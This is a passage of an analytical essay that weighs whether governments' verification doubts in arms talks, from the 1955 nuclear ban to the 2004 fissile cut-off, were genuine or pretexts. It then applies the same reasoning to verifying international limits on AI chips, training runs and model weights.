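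Other records could show more clearly what each government wanted. The *CWIHP Bulletin*, the journal of the Cold War International History Project, published extracts from transcripts of the Central Committee's meetings in Moscow, including the clash between Khrushchev and Molotov, and reported that researchers can read the transcripts. But these record what the leaders told the party. The Presidium's decision on the new arms policy, the Soviet General Staff's advice on which sites foreigners could enter, and any fallback positions for the London talks would show more about what Moscow was prepared to concede. On the Western side, it would help to know what the French defence ministry thought of Moch's instructions, and whether anyone in London had written down what Britain would do if the Soviet Union passed the test. The most useful document would be Malik's instructions for the weeks after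 10 May, if they specified how much access he could offer in return for Western agreement.

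## Signs that separate a real barrier from a convenient one

Negotiators cannot read the other government's minutes, and historians may wait decades for them. Until the archives open, both have to judge a verification doubt by what the doubting government does. Six signs make it more likely that the doubt is the decisive reason for a refusal:

1. The government states its doubt as a quantity.
2. It voiced the doubt before the other side conceded anything.
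3. The doubt bears on the measure that the government is refusing.
4. The government says what would satisfy it.
5. It pays for work to remove the doubt.
6. It asks for less inspection when detection improves or a lighter substitute appears.

Each sign helps answer one or two of the four questions about a doubt: whether it is true, sincere, relevant and decisive. A government that knows what observers are looking for can fake any of these signs, though doing so has some drawbacks.

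### Reading the signs

Outsiders can check a doubt that is stated as a number. If officials say that inspectors could miss 20 bombs, a rival's physicists can redo the calculation and help show whether the doubt is justified. The figure is also weak evidence of sincerity, because people who fear a danger usually want to know how big it is. But a government can inflate a figure by multiplying together the worst-case values for every uncertain number, which gives an alarming total that is hard to call false. The American warnings of 1955 gave no estimate of how many bombs a state could hide. The precise figures American planners produced that year were for the number of inspectors.

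A doubt first raised just after the other side accepts an offer looks like a pretext. If officials voiced it earlier, they were probably sincere, since they had no acceptance to back out of. The doubt may still not have been decisive, because officials can believe something for years without acting on it. An early doubt can also be faked by attaching a vague condition such as "effective control" to every offer, to be invoked if needed. The evidence for sincerity in 1955 is good, because Loper, Strauss and Eisenhower all said in private, months before the Soviet proposal, that nobody could verify the abolition of nuclear weapons. It is weakened by the fact that Western governments went on offering abolition anyway.

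Anyone can judge whether a doubt is relevant to a measure, because that depends on the treaty and not on anybody's motives. Difficulty in finding old plutonium is a good reason to keep some bombs but a poor reason to keep testing new ones. A government can make a weak objection look relevant by tying a measure that inspectors could check to one they could not, then refusing both. The 1955 doubt about hidden stocks was directly relevant to the nuclear ban, but not to the low troop ceilings, which the United States abandoned, or to a halt to hydrogen bomb tests, which it refused.

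The best evidence that a doubt is decisive is that a government says in advance what would remove it and then keeps its word. Officials can fake this by naming a condition they know the other side will never meet, or by adding a new condition once the other side has met the old one. The Western governments do poorly by this measure in 1955, since none of them described a standard of inspection, short of perfection, that would have been enough for a nuclear ban. The Joint Chiefs' conditions were mostly political, and the Chiefs did not soften their position when the Austrian treaty met one of those conditions.

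Verification research costs little next to an arsenal, so a government that wants a treaty has little reason to neglect it. Spending on research is therefore some evidence that a government's doubts are sincere, and acting on the results is evidence that they are also decisive. But a government can easily fake sincerity by commissioning a study to put off a decision. The evidence is stronger if the researchers are working on the problem that the government complains about. In 1955 Stassen's task groups spent months on inspection, which counts in the Americans' favour. But the planners worried mainly about surprise attack, and in January 1956 Dulles complained that the National Security Council had still not seen an adequate study of lighter inspection.

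Officials who want inspection because they fear a particular danger should ask for less of it when instruments improve or someone finds a less intrusive way to guard against that danger. If they still ask for as much or more, the demand probably serves some other purpose, so this sign helps mainly in judging whether the doubt is decisive. A government can fake flexibility by lowering one demand while raising another. Detection methods barely changed in 1955, so the sign had little chance to appear. The nearest equivalent to such a change was the Soviet offer of ground posts, which Eisenhower accepted in October, but by January Stassen wanted thirty to forty thousand inspectors.

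### Inspections under a test ban, 1958-1963

An underground nuclear test shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. Seismographs detect both from far away, but the weaker the tremor, the harder it is to tell what caused it. The United States therefore wanted the right to send teams to some suspicious sites each year, and much of its argument with the Soviet Union was about how many inspections to allow.

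American experts were optimistic at first. In *Transmittal of Report*, Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian (1958), sent the National Security Council the findings of a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe. The panel thought that about 70 observation stations in the Soviet Union and China, mobile teams with immediate access to suspicious areas and occasional overflights would be adequate to detect nuclear tests, except small underground ones. All its members agreed, including General Loper.

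That autumn the United States exploded several bombs underground, partly to learn how well seismographs could tell them from earthquakes. The results were worse than expected. CNA quotes Killian telling Eisenhower in January 1959 that the limit of detection was about 20 kilotons, not 5. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15.) Eisenhower concluded that a treaty would need either far more stations or an exemption for tests below 20 kilotons.

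The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* shows officials in June 1959 trying to set the number of inspections. Killian suggested starting at 100 a year, which he thought would give a high probability of catching any violation, and said 25 would be too few. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss at the Atomic Energy Commission, calculated that 100 would cover every event above 5 kilotons and about 5 per cent of the smaller ones.

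The two sides then moved closer, as Time's *Test Ban Chronology* and the diplomatic records show:

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 inspections a year | 3 |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| By June 1963 | 7, with a private fall-back of 5 or 6 | 3 |

The Soviet Union withdrew its offer altogether in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", and restored it about a year later.

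A simple example shows what the last few inspections were worth. Suppose seismographs leave 20 tremors a year unexplained, and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit. If one of the 20 is a secret test, three visits have a 15 per cent chance of finding it and seven have a 35 per cent chance. If five are secret tests, the chance that $n$ visits find at least one is

$$1 - \binom{15}{n} \Big/ \binom{20}{n}$$

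which is 60 per cent for three visits and 92 per cent for seven. The difference was therefore worth arguing about, though perhaps not worth losing a treaty over.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors* records the reasons each side gave in 1963 for its number of inspections. The British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, said Western governments could not ignore their scientists, who were unable to identify every event even above seismic magnitude 4. The Soviet delegates answered that the West had detected every Soviet test without any inspectors. Ormsby-Gore replied that the underground explosion they had in mind was about 50 kilotons, while the dispute was about tests below 5 or even 2 kilotons. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, said his government opposed even a single inspection in principle and had offered two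 or three only to help Kennedy with his difficulties at home. He added that the number was still an unknown for the Americans but was settled for the Soviet side.

The Soviet fear of spying had some basis. At the 1959 meeting, Thomas Gates of the Defense Department had said that on-site inspection in the Soviet Union would be of substantial intelligence value in itself. Western governments also had a reason for strictness unrelated to seismology. According to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats, they thought a weakly controlled treaty would set a bad precedent for later ones.

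Even so, the American demand changed with the evidence, tightening when the 1958 tests went badly and easing as instruments improved. In 1962 the United States detected a French underground test in the Sahara from more than 5,000 miles away, and Time reported that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, favoured giving up control posts on Soviet soil. By March 1963 The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that Washington had tacitly admitted that few inspections were necessary by asking for only seven.

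The Americans were also looking for ways to meet the Soviet number, though the drop in their minimum from 25 inspections to 7 could suggest that 25 was never a real minimum. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner pointed out to Kennedy that 38 per cent of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and 35 per cent in Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He wrote that the United States could accept Khrushchev's three inspections and add two for the Kuriles alone, which would deter cheating about as well as five anywhere. He also suggested giving up the automatic seismic stations that the United States had been demanding, because they added little.

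In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, which the Western powers had long favoured. The three governments signed a treaty 21 days after their delegates met in Moscow. The Americans had refused to ban tests they could not check but agreed to ban the ones they could, as a government with genuine doubts would.

American officials had other motives too. CNA quotes the State Department's Douglas Dillon saying in February 1959 that propaganda "has now moved into the ascendency", and Kennedy asking in June 1961 how to break off the talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible". Both men had by then concluded that the Soviet Union would not accept enough inspection, so these remarks suggest they were managing the talks' failure more than causing it. But the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department had an interest in more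 tests, which the partial treaty allowed, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. In 1999, when seismology was far better, the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a comprehensive ban. Many senators objected that the country might need to test its ageing warheads, a concern that better detection could not have addressed.

### The zero option, 1981-1987

By 1981 the Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of intermediate-range missiles against Western Europe, and NATO planned to station 572 American ones in Western Europe in response. On 18 November President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF* (1981), a briefing memorandum of 10 November, had listed this "zero option" as an open question. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 15* (1981) adopted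 it on 16 November, two days before Reagan's offer.

Many officials thought Moscow was bound to refuse, since it would be giving up about 1,100 missiles in return for a promise not to deploy missiles that did not yet exist. Thomas Graham, then at the US arms control agency, told the historian Lawrence Wittner that the administration chose the proposal to make sure the talks failed and the deployment went ahead. Other officials denied this, though all of them connected the offer with the street protests in Europe at the time. According to Wittner's article in Boston Review, Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who wrote the proposal, recalled having trouble persuading Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who wanted the American missiles in Europe and "was afraid the Soviets would accept it".

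Margaret Thatcher wrote in her memoirs that she had gone along with Reagan's zero option in the hope that the Soviets would never accept it. *Weinberger note of meeting with MT* (December 1981) records that she was "absolutely delighted", but she may have been delighted because she expected the offer to fail. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan’s Zero Option* (2013), however, argues that the critics who called the proposal propaganda were wrong.

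The Reagan administration did not behave as if zero were its only aim. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* reported that Perle and Weinberger persuaded Reagan to reject a compromise that the American and Soviet negotiators had worked out privately in 1982, and that the Kremlin rejected it too. In March 1983 Reagan shelved the zero option and proposed equal numbers of missiles instead, and American deployment began later that year.

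Then Mikhail Gorbachev accepted. In February 1987 he stopped making a missile treaty depend on limits to Reagan's planned missile defences, and by July he had agreed to eliminate the whole class of weapons worldwide. George Shultz, the secretary of state, recalled that reversing the American position after holding it through years of protest would have been "political dynamite". Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

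An offer that some of its designers wanted Moscow to refuse became a treaty. Reagan seems to have meant it even if Weinberger did not, and Reagan made the final decision. He had also made the offer in a public speech, in terms so simple that everyone could see when the other side had met them. In 1955 the Western governments made their offer in a closed subcommittee, with many conditions that few people outside had read, which made it much easier to put aside.

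Inspection followed a similar course, but the ending was less flattering to the United States. Washington had never before asked for on-site inspection in strategic talks with Moscow, and a diplomat interviewed in ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016) recalled that people thought the demand unattainable. In March 1987 the Americans proposed inspections at "any time and place". Moscow surprised them by agreeing, and in April Gorbachev offered Shultz a more thorough system than the Americans were prepared for.

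In August the United States cut back its own demand. It had wanted "challenge" inspections of factories and missile sites on 24 hours' notice, and some hard-liners had hoped this would make the Soviets refuse. But Time reported that the FBI, the CIA and several NATO allies objected because they feared the Soviets might agree. A Pentagon official said the thought of Soviet visitors walking around an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall".

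The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reports the official explanation that a total ban is easier to check than a limit. When each side could keep 100 warheads, inspectors would have had to count what came out of the factories. Once the limit was zero, the factories would close and a single missile anywhere would be a violation. This accounts well for dropping the permanent inspectors at factories, but less well for limiting surprise visits to a few places, since a total ban does nothing to stop a state from hiding missiles at an undeclared site. Weinberger gave the other reason in the same report, saying he did not want the Soviets to use verification to acquire American technology unconnected with the treaty.

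Conservatives were angry. Dewey argued in *The Verification Issue* (1987) that past Soviet violations made very strict provisions perhaps the most important part of any new treaty. Under the final terms (*Soviets Accept Inspection Offer, Clear Way for Pact*, Los Angeles Times), inspectors could name a site within four hours of landing and had to reach it within a day, but they could visit only places that had been associated with the missiles.

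The Americans had said what inspection terms would satisfy them, but when the Soviets accepted those terms, the Americans no longer wanted them. The demand was probably a pretext for the hard-liners, but the administration lowered it and signed the treaty. If the administration had been using inspection as an excuse to avoid a treaty, it would have looked for another excuse once the Soviets agreed.

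### The biological weapons protocol, 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides for no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1995 the member states began negotiating a protocol to close this gap, and in the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a complete text of about 200 pages. States would have to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants and accept a limited number of visits to them. A state accused of cheating by another member could also face an investigation.

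On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text. He said it would not catch cheats and would put American defence research and company secrets at risk. His government believed redrafting would not help, because the usual approach to arms control did not work for biological weapons.

His doubt about catching cheats was well founded. The tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a plant can clean them out within hours. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq had far wider powers than the protocol offered, and they still needed four years to get the government to admit that it had made biological weapons. They succeeded largely by tracking supplies, because Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, and could not explain what had become of some 17 tonnes. In a Pentagon experiment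 that newspapers revealed in September 2001, a team built a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether anyone would notice.

Defenders of the protocol, including most of America's European allies, replied that it had never been offered as proof of compliance. They argued that a state that wanted to cheat would have to lie in its declarations and then to visitors, which would give others more chances to catch it than the convention did. They also complained that American delegates had spent years weakening the provisions on visits and were now rejecting the text because it was weak. The Nevada plant was also the kind of project that Washington might not have wanted to declare.

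American officials had said since at least the early 1990s that nobody could verify the Biological Weapons Convention, so they did not invent the doubt in 2001. But they did not say what detection rate would be good enough, and they did not propose a stronger text. That autumn they proposed substitutes such as national criminal laws and UN investigations of suspicious outbreaks, none of which would have led to routine visits to American plants. In December John Bolton, the under secretary of state, tried to end the negotiating mandate, and the conference reviewing the convention adjourned for a year.

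The doubt was well founded and most likely sincere. A perfect detector would also have removed the worry about secrets, since it would reveal only weapons. It is less certain that the Bush administration would then have signed. In the same year it rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so it was not eager to be bound by international agreements.

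### The cut-off treaty, 2004

President Bill Clinton proposed a worldwide cut-off in the production of fissile material for weapons in 1993, and the UN General Assembly called by consensus for an "effectively verifiable" treaty. The United States supported that wording for a decade. In July 2004, after a policy review under George W. Bush, its delegate in Geneva said that the United States still wanted a cut-off but no longer believed that anyone could verify one effectively. The government argued that any inspection thorough enough to be worth having would cost too much and intrude on the security of the states that signed.

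Some of the difficulty can be calculated. A large plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel might handle 800 tonnes of fuel a year, of which about 1 per cent is plutonium. If inspectors can measure the plutonium to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg a year, enough for 16 bombs at 5 kg each. Submarines are also hard to verify, because American ones run on weapon-grade uranium and the navy does not let foreigners examine its fuel.

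The other side's case was at least as good. The IAEA had inspected the same kinds of plant in Japan and Germany for decades, using cameras and seals as well as scales. The Perkins panel had concluded in 1961, with much poorer instruments, that a cut-off was verifiable enough. 80 kg is less than a tenth of one per cent of the American stock of plutonium, which the treaty would have left alone, though the same amount would have mattered much more to Pakistan or India, whose arsenals were far smaller.

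In 2006 the United States presented a draft treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The draft had no international inspection and left each government to monitor the others by its own means. That is a strange offer from a government using verification as a pretext. The draft could have been designed to be rejected, because many states had insisted on verification from the start and were unlikely to give it up. A simpler reading is that the administration did not mind ending production but did not want inspectors in American plants. The United States had not made plutonium for weapons since 1988, or highly enriched uranium for them since 1964, so the treaty would have restricted it little.

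In 2009 President Barack Obama returned to supporting a verified cut-off treaty. The instruments had changed little in five years, but different officials were in office. Pakistan then blocked the negotiations because a cut-off would leave it with less material than India, a deadlock that inspections could not resolve.

### Weighing several signs together

The table scores the American position in each case. Several entries are judgement calls, particularly those on research.

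| Sign | Nuclear ban, 1955 | Test ban, 1958-1963 | Missile inspection, 1987 | Germ weapons protocol, 2001 | Cut-off, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as a quantity | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Voiced before a concession | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bears on the measure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Says what would satisfy | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pays for work on it | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
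| Demand falls | No | Yes | Yes, after Moscow agreed | No | Dropped altogether |

How much should a fair judge conclude from a column like this? Suppose that 60 per cent of governments with a decisive doubt show any given sign, and so do 40 per cent of governments with a pretext. Seeing the sign then multiplies the odds that the doubt is decisive by 60/40, or 1.5. A judge who begins at even odds and sees one sign moves from 50 per cent to 60, which is hardly worth announcing. If he sees all six, and they are independent, the odds become

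$$1.5^6 \approx 11.4$$

to one, or about 92 per cent. A judge who began as a sceptic, at 20 per cent, would end at 74.

A sign has a 40 per cent chance of being absent if the doubt was decisive and 60 per cent if it was a pretext, so each absence multiplies the odds that the doubt was decisive by two-thirds. For the nuclear ban of 1955, two signs are present, three are absent and one is partial. If we ignore the partial one, the odds are $1.5^2 \times (2/3)^3 \approx 0.67$, a probability of 40 per cent. For the troop ceilings the doubt also fails on relevance, and the same calculation gives 23 per cent. The inputs are invented, so these results only illustrate the reasoning. In practice the signs also differ in strength. Irrelevance should count for much more than a missing figure, and a demand that falls as detection improves should count for more than a research budget.

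The independence of the signs matters as much as their number. One good scientist in the right office can produce the estimate, the early warning and the research programme, and those three signs should then count as one. In the test-ban talks, Killian and Wiesner account for many of the entries in the American column. If the six signs in that column amount to only two independent ones, the judge should stop at 69 per cent. An observer can partly correct for this by looking for signs from people who disagree with each other. General Loper's agreement with Bethe's panel in 1958 is stronger evidence than another memorandum from Killian would have been, because the Defense Department had little wish for a test ban.

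### Mistaking a real barrier for an excuse

People who want a treaty can make the opposite mistake of treating every technical objection as political, which Noel-Baker's quotation from Madariaga encourages. During the test-ban talks, the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavern. The theory was convenient for anyone who wanted to keep testing, and the Harvard Crimson said in March 1963 that it had been disproven.

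The theory was right, because in a big enough cavity the pressure on the walls is too low to crush the rock, and much less of the energy turns into seismic waves. In 1966 the United States tested this in a Mississippi salt dome, in a cavity left by an earlier, larger blast, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than normal. At that rate a 5-kiloton test would look like one of about 70 tonnes. Hiding it would take a cavern about 85 metres across, which is hard to dig in secret, and Allen Dulles of the CIA had told the 1959 meeting that earth-moving was easy to spot. So the doubt was valid but less serious than it sounded, and asking who benefited from it could not have shown that.

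In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The American government said that germs had leaked from a weapons plant, while Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, partly because the American government was making so many accusations at the time. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military was responsible, and researchers later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The scientists had good reason to be wary, though, because another American accusation of those years, that Soviet allies in Asia were spraying a toxic "yellow rain", rested on samples that turned out to be largely bee droppings.

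A government with genuine doubts can also lack these signs for innocent reasons. If it publishes exactly what its instruments can detect, it shows a cheat how small a violation would escape detection. In June 1959 the American experts on detection unanimously opposed releasing even a summary of their reports, because it would have revealed their whole position before they met the Soviet scientists. Negotiators also avoid saying what would satisfy them, because the other side will then offer slightly less. Before counting silence as evidence of a pretext, an observer should find out whether the government gave its figures to anyone in confidence, such as an ally or a committee of Congress.

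The danger of wrongly dismissing a doubt depends on the treaty. If the United States had wrongly dismissed the doubt about hidden stocks and destroyed its last bombs, it might have faced a rival with a hundred. If it had wrongly dismissed the doubt about small underground explosions, the Soviet Union might have carried out a few secret tests while thousands of American warheads remained in place. In 1959 Killian saw that officials were arguing about the odds of catching a violation without having worked out how much harm one would do. He proposed a study of what the United States would risk if the Soviet Union carried out a few tests undetected, and Dillon asked him to get it started.

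## Verification doubts in talks about limits on AI

The United States and China have not negotiated limits on artificial intelligence, though by late 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue and to warn each other about serious incidents. Some of the people who build the most capable systems now want to slow down, but they worry about how to check that rivals are slowing down too. In May 1955, Western governments came under pressure when the Soviet Union accepted terms they had proposed. Neither the United States nor China has yet accepted the other's terms on AI, so we can ask whether the doubts about verification are justified before either government has a concession it wants to back out of.

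Most proposals for limits on AI would restrict computing power, because outsiders can count chips more easily than they can judge software. Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. The usual unit for comparing chips is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

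### What inspectors could check

Three technical studies cover most of the subject. Scher and Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI any time soon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, is a RAND working paper. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten looked for the size at which a hidden site becomes too small to find. (A GPU is the most common kind of AI chip.) These researchers have reason to hope that verification can work, so their admissions of difficulty are stronger evidence than their optimism.

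The table sorts the doubts by what inspectors could do about them. Some of the entries are judgement calls.

| What a treaty might cover | Possible now | Needs development | Probably impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres and chips | Find undisguised sites above about 10 megawatts; count chips at declared sites; follow new chips from the factory | Chips that prove where they are | Finding every site with a few hundred chips |
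| Training runs | Confirm that a declared site is switched off | Records of chip use that a rival can trust; hardware that stops chips from training together | Ruling out a small run at undeclared sites |
| Use of running models | Interview staff and protect informers | Proof that the model under test is the one in use | Watching models outside monitored sites |
| Copied weights | Guard the sites that hold them | Security good enough to stop a state's spies | Proving that no copy exists elsewhere |
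| Falling computing needs | Lower the limit as published methods improve | Ways to check restrictions on research | Knowing how efficient a secret method is |

### Large data centres and chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, for much the same reason that nuclear inspectors count material. Inspectors could start immediately and would need only permission to enter data centres, where they would count the chips and install cameras to show that none are removed.

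Chips might eventually report their own position by answering signals from servers in known places. Because nothing travels faster than light, the delay would limit how far away a chip could be. A chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Each chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but if a government extracted the key, another device could sign replies from wherever the chip was supposed to be.

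New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a monitored site. As a last resort, governments could stop production.

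Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, drafted a treaty that depends on this kind of tracking. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they argue that even a classified government programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels. They also want governments to buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them for use in an unmonitored building.

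A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites. A centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. The researcher Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images, and it found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 chips has the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

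Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A team that could visit 500 sites a year would need at most three years for the first group, but 20 to 60 years for the second. Both counts leave out disguised sites, and they don't think anyone can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

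### A hidden stock of chips

We can divide the number of AI chips that nobody can account for by the number needed for one large training run, just as we divided the fissile material that inspectors could not account for by the amount in one bomb.

The world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips in 2025, according to figures Koopmanschap and Barten take from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder and would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is about 5 per cent of the total, close to the uncertainty we estimated for plutonium when inspectors have good records.

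If we treat each chip as one H100-equivalent, a million chips would fill ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred sites of 10,000. The number of training runs they could support depends on how big a run the treaty allows. If each chip does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum, it does about $3.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations in a 100-day run. The table uses the limits in four published proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list, plus one intermediate value.

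| Largest permitted run (operations) | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Runs possible at once on a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ (Scher and colleagues) | 290 | 0.3 megawatts | 3,500 |
| $10^{25}$ (a 2025 "pause button" proposal) | 2,900 | 3 megawatts | 350 |
| $10^{26}$ | 29,000 | 29 megawatts | 35 |
| $10^{27}$ (two further proposals) | 290,000 | 290 megawatts | 3 |

A treaty that bans only runs above $10^{27}$ operations is fairly easy to police, because a violator would need a site that uses as much electricity as a small city, or many smaller sites working together. A limit of $10^{24}$ is much harder to police, because the chips needed to violate it would fit in three shipping containers. As with bombs, a hidden stock of chips matters more when the limit is stricter.

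Like an inventory difference, a million unaccounted chips may have an innocent explanation. Most of them are probably spread among firms and universities that nobody has traced, and a university's 200 chips cannot be used in a secret training run unless someone connects them to thousands of others. The figure is also out of date, since factories have made many more chips since Epoch's count. But a rival can check this figure, unlike the American warnings of March 1955.

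### Training runs at known sites

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out how the chips are being used. One method is to account for the chips' computing time. The operator of a data centre records which jobs ran on which chips, and inspectors rerun a sample to check the records. If the declared jobs use nearly all the available time, too little is left for a secret training run.

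A site with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days in a year. If inspectors cannot explain 5 per cent of them, or 1.8 million, the operator could have hidden six runs of $10^{25}$ operations, which take about 290,000 chip-days each on the assumptions above. A run of $10^{27}$ operations takes 29 million chip-days, so the operator could not have hidden one. In a country with ten million chips, however, the same 5 per cent would be enough for six of these larger runs.

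The rerun needs a computer that both governments trust not to leak the other's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart think would be hard to achieve. They prefer to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chip that only answers users' questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only very slow ones to anything outside the group. The groups could still serve customers but could not combine efficiently for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

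They also describe a secure processor that sits beside each chip, checks what the chip is doing and destroys itself if someone tampers with it. In November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly expect, in their 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance*, that states could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". So the doubt about verifying training runs at known sites is well founded today, but governments could remove much of it by funding this work.

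Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance, any of which could in principle catch a violation. Three use hardware, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. They consider the six largely independent. If each had an even chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch it with probability

$$1 - 0.5^6 \approx 0.98$$

But they also say that a state could probably get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. That leaves the three methods that rely on people, which together would catch 88 per cent of violations if they were independent, but they may not be. A government that picks loyal staff and frightens the rest defeats both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. As with hidden bombs in the 1950s, this would probably be easier in Beijing than in Washington.

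### Running models and copied weights

Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to monitor how people use a finished model, because inspectors would have to know about every copy. If developers kept the weights inside one well-guarded data centre, inspectors could watch that centre. They could also use protected areas on recent Nvidia chips to confirm that the model under test is the one the company actually runs, without either side seeing the other's secrets. But this would not show that the test measured the right danger, and Scher and Thiergart say the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

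Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about AI in mobile devices and weapons, where they expect both technical and political barriers. A government would have to let foreigners examine the software inside its drones.

Many people want to limit automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Limits on training runs would only partly cover it. Thousands of copies of a model can write code and design experiments without exchanging much data, so they could still work over connections too slow for a large training run. Inspectors would have to find out what the copies were working on, which is the kind of checking states are least ready to do.

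Copied weights are the hardest case. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so a count at the guarded site would show nothing missing. Good security can make theft less likely, but no inspection can show that a government does not already have a copy.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

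Nuclear accounting works because matter is conserved. If a reactor made 81 kg of plutonium and the stores hold 65, the other 16 must be somewhere else. The same logic applies to chips but not to model weights, because copying them uses up no material.

Other differences favour the inspectors. A plutonium core can sit in a cellar for decades and still work, while a hidden chip is useless without power and cooling. The chip will also probably be worn out or obsolete within a decade. Companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States hold the best records. A Chinese official could not alter these as easily as a Soviet official could have altered the logs at Chelyabinsk-40, although an American official would have more influence over Nvidia's.

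The biggest difficulty with no nuclear equivalent is that the "bomb" keeps getting smaller. It takes about as much plutonium to make a simple bomb as it did in 1955. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard was halving about every eight months, almost a threefold fall each year. Suppose governments stop all new chip production. If $H$ chips are hidden, half of them wear out every $L$ years, a dangerous run needs $c$ chips today, and that need falls by a factor of $g$ each year, then the number of hidden runs after $t$ years is

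$$N(t) = \frac{H \times 2^{-t/L} \times g^{t}}{c}$$

With a million hidden chips, 100,000 per run, $L = 5$ and $g = 3$, the number of possible runs rises from 10 to 68 in two years without any new chips. A plutonium cut-off at least stops the hidden stock from growing.

A treaty could slow the fall by restricting research into better training methods, as Scher and colleagues propose. If $g$ dropped to 1.2, the number after two years would be 11. But a research restriction is harder to check than a chip count, because a researcher can have an idea anywhere. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of such a restriction for future work, and expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other kinds of checking.

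No one knows how much harm one violation of an AI limit would cause, whereas planners in 1955 had rough estimates of what a hundred hidden bombs could do. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors proved that a model used fewer operations than the limit or scored below some level on a test, whether that made it safe would be a separate question.

### Could any AI treaty be verified?

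A sceptic can argue from these difficulties against AI treaties in general. Software is easy to copy, small sites are easy to hide, and the computing needed for a dangerous model gets closer each year to what a small site can hold. So a treaty would bind only honest governments, and it would become less effective over time.

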